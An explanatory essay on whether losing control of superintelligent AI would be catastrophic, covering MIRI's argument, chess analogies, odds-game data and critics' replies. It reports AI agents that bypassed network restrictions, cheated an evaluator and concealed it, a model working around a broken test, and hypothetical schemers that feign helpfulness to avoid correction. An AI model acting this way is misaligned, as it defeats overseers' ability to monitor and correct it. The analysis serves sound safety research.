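# What is known and what remains uncertain about the outcomes of losing control of superintelligent AI

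## The claim, its terms and its premises

Loss of control of superintelligent AI is a hypothetical event in which AI systems far more capable than people operate outside anyone's control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised similar concerns in the mid-twentieth century. The subject reached governments in 2023, when leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular scientific review of what advanced AI might do.

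Some researchers are confident that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would cause a permanent catastrophe, but they say they cannot tell when or how it would happen.

### A conditional claim

The best-known advocates of the confident view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), they argue that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods and understanding.

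This claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence with present methods, and it does not include a forecast that anyone will. "Catastrophe is coming" is a stronger claim, because it also requires believing that developers will go ahead before their methods improve and before governments stop them. MIRI's researchers do not regard catastrophe as inevitable, because they argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

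The two claims can have very different probabilities. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the probability that someone builds superintelligence with present methods, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. If those probabilities were 20% and 95%, to use invented figures, the product would be 19%. A person with those beliefs would be nearly certain of the conditional claim but still think the catastrophe probably won't happen. A treaty that halted development would lower the 20% without changing the 95%.

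*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) instead claims that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is misaligned, a takeover is likely. This version assumes the bad goals that MIRI has to argue for. Anyone who rejects the paper's claim must hold that misaligned AI would be unlikely to seek excessive power.

### Superintelligent, goal-directed, misaligned

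Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and persuasion. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. The definition does not require consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the idea that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous as a common misconception.

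A system is goal-directed if it picks actions by their expected effect on some result and changes them when something gets in the way. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, the top chess program, which immediately changes its plan when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply desires or emotions.

A misaligned system has goals or tendencies that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. A UN scientific panel distinguished misalignment from ordinary error in a September 2026 brief, quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel explained that a system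 that gives wrong answers through ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, while a system whose actions work together towards an unwanted goal may become worse, because it gets better at reaching that goal.

This definition of misalignment is broad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it would include a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Showing that future AI will be misaligned to some degree is therefore easy, but does little to support the catastrophic conclusion. That conclusion requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh that concern.

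### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The requirement about regaining control excludes cases where an AI agent deletes the wrong files and an engineer then shuts it down.

Other definitions are looser. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares with the safety report's wording, requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An episode that people easily end can meet the Code's definition but not the safety report's stricter one. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues object that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to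 set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as a dependable food supply, through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control of it. Systems far less capable than a superintelligence could cause such a loss. Their concept is closer to what other writers call disempowerment, in which people lose effective influence over the course of civilisation whether or not they survive.

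Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. A person may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may be unintended. Most of the research has focused on unintended behaviour. In the passive form, which requires no deception or resistance, people hand over important decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes this to decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight.

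MIRI's argument concerns active loss of control, and it fails if superintelligent systems turn out not to seek power. Passive loss of control would still be possible, because it does not depend on power-seeking.

### Three conditions, and a case that met them

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading monitors and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity, or tendency, to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people must deploy it in an environment that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

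In 2026 a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together outside a laboratory exercise. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed these three factors in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes what AI agents did during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI between May and July. They bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

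Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject this description. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they argue that words such as "rogue" distract investigators from the design of the test environment and the decisions of management. The panel concedes part of the point, since its own default interpretation is that the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity. But a badly secured environment is one of the three conditions, and it does not explain why the agents set out to cheat. The episode is good evidence that capable systems can pursue goals nobody assigned, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the goal was to cheat on an evaluation and people stopped the activity.

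### The premises in order

The argument from superintelligence to catastrophe has six premises:

1. AI can far exceed human ability.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will be wrong, meaning that they conflict with what people intend.
4. It will seek power, because power helps with most goals.
5. It will prevail over the people who try to stop it.
6. People will die, or lose their influence over the future for good.

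Each premise depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. Someone who accepts the first premise as certain and gives each of the other five a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together a chance of about 59%. At 98% each, the figure is about 90%. High confidence in the conclusion therefore requires even higher confidence in every premise, or some reason to think that the conclusion could be reached without the weakest ones.

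The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument, as Thorstad sets it out, begins differently and has six premises: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The date and the incentives make his argument a forecast. Without them, it is close to MIRI's conditional claim, which does not depend on whether or when anyone will build superintelligent AI.

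### Who holds what

MIRI's researchers accept all six premises, and its leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. Bengio and colleagues take no side. They report that some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sceptics dispute different premises. Thorstad grants that power would serve many goals but denies that anyone has shown that AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps besides the one that expects extinction or permanent disempowerment. One expects superintelligence soon and believes that whoever builds it first will keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The other expects AI to take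 over much human work without overturning civilisation. Rose Hadshar took a more cautious position in a 2023 evidence review, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Three grades of support

The premises have different kinds of support, which can be sorted into three grades. A premise is *observed* to the extent that people have seen it happen in real systems, including in experiments. It is *extrapolated* if the evidence comes from weaker systems or narrower settings and has to be extended to superintelligence. It is *argued only* if it rests on reasoning about what such a system would do, with no close precedent to measure. The grades do not rank the premises by probability, because an argument without data can still be sound and a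 trend in good data can stop holding.

Extrapolating from test results is difficult even for present systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies covering eight properties relevant to active loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would apply to real use. No study scored highly on the last question. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious gaps. The models covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review leaves out the 2026 incident and a generation of more capable systems. Uuk and colleagues add that their findings do not disconfirm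 the theoretical arguments, which concern abilities that the tested models may not have had.

### Can AI far exceed human ability?

If the claim is strictly conditional, the first premise is there to show that the condition is worth worrying about. If superintelligence were impossible, the claim would have no practical importance.

MIRI's researchers start with the record of automation. Once computers could do a task at all, they usually went on to do it far better than people, with little or no pause at the human level. In Go, a board game long thought to demand intuition, programs went in about a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and no record of human play, and became stronger than any human player in three days. Protein structure prediction followed a similar course.

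General-purpose systems have since improved quickly in subjects where people compete. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems for the first time. Amadori and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 model matched the 175th-best of 150,000 contestants in competitive programming, and that a later OpenAI model took second place at the finals of a world championship in optimisation programming. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that AI could reason at expert level in mathematics and science, and that the complexity of the tasks it can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

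There are also physical reasons to doubt that human ability is the upper limit. MIRI's researchers point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that a computer's memory can be far larger than a brain's. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems may also come to improve their own design, which would speed up further improvement.

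None of this guarantees steady progress. Bengio and colleagues describe abilities as "jagged" because systems that excel at hard problems can fail at easier ones, and shortages of data or energy could slow progress. Those are better reasons to expect delay or unevenness than a permanent limit at the human level. Superhuman ability has been observed in particular fields, but superhuman ability at nearly all cognitive work in one system is an extrapolation, which goes furthest beyond the evidence for strategy and persuasion. Go and competitive programming provide a clear score for training a system and measuring its ability, while a long political or military plan provides nothing comparable until it has run its course.

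## Being sure of an outcome while unsure of the route

People who hold the confident view are nearly certain of the outcome, meaning the end state for humanity, but do not know the route, meaning the sequence of events that leads to it. People often make predictions of this kind, and many are sound, although it can seem that someone who cannot foresee any of the steps has no grounds for foreseeing where they lead.

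### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out the reasoning in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would predict the same next move for either player, the one that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against the belief.

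In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict the turns, and does not even need to know where the drive starts, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. For that, he only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Such predictions work because the driver chooses turns in order to arrive, and takes another road if one is closed. One reader of the essay compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature will stay near 20°C. Another reader objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom of the table after unpredictable bounces, though no intelligence guides it there. Replies pointed out that someone who knows the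 odds of every bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but predicting that Kasparov will win takes more than the odds of each of his moves. One must also know that he is trying to win. And if something blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, while a player with a goal looks for another way to reach it.

As people become more confident of a program's strength, they become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he could not write convincingly about a character far more intelligent than himself. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

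In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof does not rule out predicting some of the decisions, or their result. Vinge was more pessimistic and wrote of an "opaque wall across the future". Vingean uncertainty is named after him but rejects that view.

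A thought experiment shows how someone can be sure of an outcome while unsure of the route. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible chess moves, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has a strength the spectator missed, while a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

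### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, built their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around this idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls", about details that may be unknowable, from "easy calls", about an overall direction that is clear to anyone who understands a few basic principles. They regard the claim in the book's title as an easy call, and the strategy a superintelligence would use and the technologies it would invent as hard calls.

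Their main example is the chess engine Stockfish. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that they could not predict Stockfish's moves in a match against them but could easily predict that it would win. They expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world.

Timing is also hard to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first person to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and who helped warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Even he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

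The book also contains a detailed story of an AI takeover, which its authors do not offer as a forecast. *Resources for Part II* explains that each step in a story may be plausible while the whole story is very unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. The authors are confident of the ending because they think many other stories lead to it. Showing that one step is doubtful therefore does not refute their conclusion, unless every other route depends on that step.

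Hardly anyone disputes that some calls are easy. The dispute is over whether this is one of them, and the chess comparison helps only if the situation resembles chess in the ways that make the winner predictable. There are four:

- a known destination: observers know what the player is trying to achieve;
- a large advantage in skill;
- a domain rich enough for skill to matter;
- comparable starting resources.

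### How large the advantage has to be

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on the advantage. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

*Some comments on the Rating system*, from an old handbook of the world chess federation (FIDE), gives a formula for calculating a player's expected score from the difference in ratings, as a close approximation to FIDE's own tables. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, a player who leads by 100 points has an expected score of 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses only the ratings, so a person who could not foresee any of the moves could still use it to bet on the result.

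The formula also shows that a player can be clearly stronger without being nearly certain to win. A player with a 100-point lead often fails to win. Some doubt remains even when the gap is very large. The formula gives a grandmaster rated 2650 an expected score of 0.987 against a player rated 1900. FIDE's rounded tables put that score at exactly 100%, but its rules still set how many points the grandmaster loses if defeated, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*.

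Chess ratings are based on past games, but no superintelligence has ever competed against humanity. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that people can predict Kasparov's victories because he has a record of beating ordinary masters. Advocates of the confident view have to establish the AI's advantage in another way, and they do so partly by definition. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's description of an advanced stage of AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively". That is a much higher standard than surpassing the best individual humans, and it is the relevant one because the AI's opponent would be a civilisation of more than eight billion people with their own computers. According to AI Frontiers, however, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI on the level of a moderate human genius would prevail,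 because it could copy itself at will and think faster without rest. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about conflict, and Stockfish's chess results are not evidence for it.

### A destination nobody knows

The goal of each player in a chess game is known, but nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would be trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect its goals to be strange and hard to foresee. Their Stockfish comparison supports the prediction that a smarter AI will more reliably achieve its goals, whatever they are. This would also be true of an AI that wanted people to flourish, so the comparison shows only that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be likely to achieve them, not that its goals will be wrong.

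The advocates fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals would give an AI reasons to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which someone finds superconducting cables in an alien machine and can guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens use it for. Similarly, the airport passenger could expect to leave the city without knowing the destination, if there were reason to think that all the likely destinations lie outside it.

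If the thesis holds for nearly all the goals that training might produce, observers know enough about the outcome to make the prediction. If it fails for a sizeable share of them, the chess argument is still a reason to be confident that the AI will achieve its goals, but it provides little basis for predicting what will happen to people.

### Where extra skill makes no difference

More intelligence soon stops helping in tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play the game perfectly too.

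The real world is far richer than tic-tac-toe, and every game takes place inside it. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. In a rich domain, a more capable agent may also have options that others would not recognise as solutions. He gives the example of a person from the eleventh century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner but, not knowing the relevant physics, has no reason to think it could cool a house.

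People can also deliberately limit the actions available to a system. A novice playing a chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be sure it won't knock over the board. Engineers who restrict an AI system's network access and permissions are trying to limit it in a similar way. The agents that bypassed network restrictions at OpenAI in 2026 show that such measures can fail against systems well short of superintelligence. But those restrictions were poorly secured, so the episode is weak evidence about what careful engineering could achieve.

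### Playing without a rook or a queen

Chess players start with equal armies, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and weapons. Such mismatches can be studied in chess games played at "odds", where the stronger player starts without some of its pieces.

For years a grandmaster with an extra knight could expect to beat a computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists earlier matches at this handicap, the last in January 2022, and the grandmasters won them all, by scores such as 5–1 and 4–2. Volunteers then trained a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, specifically for games played at a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with the same handicap and time limit, and won 14 of 18 games.

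Leela has since played with much larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares slow and fast games at rook odds, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without only a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
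| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

Enough skill can evidently make up for a large material deficit, so equal resources are not essential. Other grandmasters and several international masters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong came out ahead. In the slow rook-odds games, no human won with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela made the positions so complicated that its opponents gradually lost their advantage.

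Leela's skill could not make up for every handicap, though. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost to Leela 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. But Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura drew a very fast match in which Leela started without its queen.

The humans did much better when they had more time. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, a difference of almost 600 points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a knight-odds match in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang also did better with more time. In ten games with three minutes a side, he lost six and drew four. In the other four games, which gave him longer to think, he won one and drew three. By analogy, people would do better in a conflict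 that unfolded slowly enough for them to find their mistakes. But an AI that thinks many times faster than people might leave them as short of time as Liang was in the three-minute games.

The program's training also mattered. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes how an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish at rook odds, drew after about 20 games and won after about 30 more. In a reply, another player explained that Stockfish does poorly in such games because it assumes its opponent will play perfectly, while Leela's odds versions assume strong but fallible play and exploit the mistakes. An estimate of how large a head start people need, based on matches up to 2022, would soon have been badly wrong.

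The Elo score also doesn't show how often the weaker player avoids defeat, which would matter in a conflict with AI because humanity might be content with a draw. Leela scored 71% in the slow rook-odds games, but the humans won or drew 13 of the 31, or 42%.

These results don't give us a figure for the real world. An AI could acquire money, computers and human helpers as it went along, whereas chess pieces never change sides. People could also refuse to start the game. The odds games support the modest conclusion that a sufficiently large head start can beat superhuman skill, and that people are poor at judging in advance how large it has to be.

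### What no intelligence can predict

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that some processes can't be predicted, however intelligent the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate.

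AI Impacts estimates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes as wide as a disk. Nobody can locate a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. Even if more precise measurement were possible, a tenfold improvement would extend the prediction by fewer than one and a half bounces.

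Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in the same way. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

But control does not always require prediction. One reader of the article replied that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without calculating a dozen bounces ahead. People cannot forecast next month's weather, so they prepare for whatever comes. Another reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others answered that this works only while the agent keeps measuring and pushing, and that a rival with quicker reactions can cancel the pushes.

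The objection is therefore strongest against a plan that the AI cannot correct once it has begun. Chaos would be a problem for an AI that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt. If the AI could instead fail unnoticed and try again, chaos would make its route harder to predict without making the outcome much less certain.

### Two kinds of route

"We don't know how it would happen" can refer to two periods. One begins once a superintelligence has a large advantage, and the unknown is how it would use that advantage. The other comes before that point, and the unknowns are who builds the system, how gradually its abilities grow, which safeguards surround it, and how governments and the public respond.

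The chess argument applies to the AI's own moves. Not knowing those moves weakens the prediction only a little, because the AI would choose them to reach its goal and would change them if they failed. The argument does not apply to the earlier history, because no single player steers it. Companies, governments, investors and voters want different things, and if a law or an accident diverts events, there may be nothing to bring them back to the same outcome. Szilard, similarly, knew that a bomb was possible but could not infer from this which country would build it first or whether nuclear-armed rivals would destroy each other.

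The boundary between the two periods may be blurred. A system that hid its misalignment from its developers would already be steering some events before it had an overwhelming advantage, although people would still be making most of the decisions.

Kraus's review of the book concentrates on this earlier period. The book's takeover story begins when an AI named Sable finishes training. Sable is capable enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds it implausible that society would be so inattentive. In reality, people have paid at least some attention to the risk, and in September 2026 a UN panel published its brief on misaligned agents and the loss of human control. Such warnings may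 not lead to adequate safeguards.

In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that alarm would help much, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. They also doubt that developers can make AI safe step by step, with each generation of systems helping to align the next. They argue that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone do not show how a stronger one will behave, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus answers that they have not shown why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems too powerful to stop. If abilities grow gradually, each generation may be similar enough to the last for what was learned from one to apply to the next. The speed of takeoff, AI's progress from roughly human-level to far beyond it, therefore affects the outcome as well as its timing.

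MIRI's claim avoids some of this uncertainty because it applies only to present methods, which excludes cases where researchers first find much better ones. This makes the claim narrower and easier to defend, but it is hard to test unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a present method. If developers improved today's techniques a little with every generation and ended up with a safe superintelligence, a critic would say that present methods had worked, while a defender could say that the methods had changed.

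### When uncertainty about the route is harmless

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty about the earlier history affects confidence in the outcome. Take the probability of each route, multiply it by the probability of catastrophe if that route occurs, and add up the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(route) × P(catastrophe given that route).

The numbers below are invented. In one column the danger is similar on all three routes, and in the other it varies widely. A forecaster first gives the routes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and later changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

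| Route | First weight | Later weight | Chance of catastrophe, similar danger | Chance of catastrophe, varied danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls far ahead | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Several developers advance together | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Governments slow development | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Total with first weights** | | | **0.915** | **0.56** |
| **Total with later weights** | | | **0.915** | **0.32** |

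When the danger is similar on every route, the forecaster's change of mind makes no difference to the total, which stays between 0.90 and 0.95 whatever the weights. The forecaster can therefore be confident of the outcome while knowing nothing about which route history will take. When the danger varies between routes, the total can lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the weights. To be confident of catastrophe, a forecaster with those beliefs must also be confident that history will take the most dangerous route.

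Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the danger is high on every route to a superintelligence built with present methods, while Kraus believes that safeguards, public alarm and gradual development could make some routes much safer than others. Stockfish's record cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how a superintelligence's goals and circumstances depend on the history that produced it.

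The calculation also leaves out routes that nobody has thought of. If the forecaster in the similar-danger case reserves a probability of 0.2 for unlisted routes and gives them a 0.5 chance of catastrophe, the total falls from 0.915 to about 0.83. Long-range forecasts should probably include such an allowance, which changes the most confident forecasts the most.

A column of high numbers may also be weaker evidence than it seems. All three numbers could depend on one assumption, such as that nobody will learn to give an AI the goals they intend, and all three would fall if that assumption were wrong. *Against a General Factor of Doom*, from AI Impacts, warns of a related problem, which is that people who answer many specific questions about AI risk may be giving their overall level of pessimism each time. Someone who filled in the table that way would give every route a similar number and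 then conclude, without further argument, that the route did not matter.

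## Whether a superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended

The comparison with chess doesn't show that a superintelligence would have goals, or that its goals would be the wrong ones. Such a system might be like a very powerful calculator that does nothing until someone uses it, or it might pursue exactly the goals its developers intended.

### Why long, hard tasks might produce goals

Developers build most modern AI systems in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In recent years, developers have applied reinforcement learning to increasingly long tasks, such as repairing a large program.

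MIRI's researchers argue that solving long problems and behaving in a goal-directed way are almost the same thing. A fixed routine may be enough for a task of a few steps, but a long task usually involves something the routine doesn't cover. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of meeting an unexpected obstacle. A system that can't recover will finish a 100-step task 13% of the time, while one that gets past nine obstacles out of ten will finish it 82% of the time. Training on such tasks therefore favours systems that keep track of the result, notice when a step has failed and try something else.

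An early example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. One task was to break into a server and retrieve some text, but the server had failed to start because of a mistake in the test's setup. The model started a new copy of the server that output the text. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case in their book to show how training for success on difficult problems can produce a system that behaves as if it wants to succeed.

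### Whether capable systems could remain tools

Critics have long replied that a system can be very capable without being an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" and gave the example of Google Maps, which searches many routes and displays the best one but does nothing if the driver ignores the advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of specialised services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, none of which would need long-term goals.

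Pretraining provides some evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring goals with it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training a network purely to predict should produce a predictor, not an agent. He reports that this has stayed true as networks have grown much larger, though he allows that it might stop being true. The case for goal-directedness therefore depends on the second stage of training.

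The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents act for purposes that people impose on them, while living things have purposes of their own. He sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop their own purposes, but thinks developers can still choose other directions. Even without purposes of its own in Shea's sense, a system can be dangerous. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a moving target even though its only purpose is the one its makers gave it.

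Developers are also unlikely to build only tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would displace tools because users would not have to carry out an agent's advice themselves. The leading companies now train and sell agents. MIRI's claim is about superintelligence built with present methods, which include reinforcement learning on long tasks. A superintelligence that only made predictions would be an exception to MIRI's argument, but these companies are not building that kind of system.

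A better reason for doubt is that a system may pursue a goal persistently within a task and have no goals beyond it. Stockfish responds to every move its opponent makes but does nothing to improve its chances in the next game. People would be in the way of an AI's goal only if that goal extended far into the world or the future. Training on longer tasks makes such goals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since even a year-long project has an end. People have observed goal-directed behaviour within tasks many times, but it is an extrapolation to say that a superintelligence would have goals reaching far beyond its tasks.

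### The comparison with evolution

If a superintelligence does have goals, they might be good. A common argument that they would not be starts from human evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain only by how well people passed on their genes, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. People want sweet food, sex and friendship, which correlated with reproduction in the environment where humans evolved. Once people had better technology, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

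Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to reward one thing and get an AI with other drives that happened to coincide with it during training. They think nobody can foresee what those drives will favour once the system has options it never had in training.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that training an AI works differently from natural selection. Natural selection acted on the genome, which only sets up a brain that then learns from a lifetime of experience. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what the network does. Pope thinks a person's upbringing is a closer comparison, and people often come to care about things their upbringing rewarded. Developers can also notice a bad tendency and retrain the system, which natural selection could not do. Despite contraception, most adults have children, and there are more than eight billion people.

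The comparison shows that a process can select for a result without producing a mind that aims at that result. But it is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens or how far the resulting goals will be from the intended one. Pope's point about correction is important, but it applies only to tendencies that developers can see.

### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument is that training will probably produce a goal nobody intended, because far more unintended goals than intended ones fit the training data. Suppose developers want an AI that helps people, and reward it whenever graders judge that it has helped. A system that aims to help will score well, but so will one that aims for the graders' approval or for high scores. A system with an unrelated goal may also score well, if it behaves helpfully to avoid correction so that it can pursue that goal later. Because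 all these systems score equally well, the scores don't favor the one that aims to help. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines versions of this counting argument.

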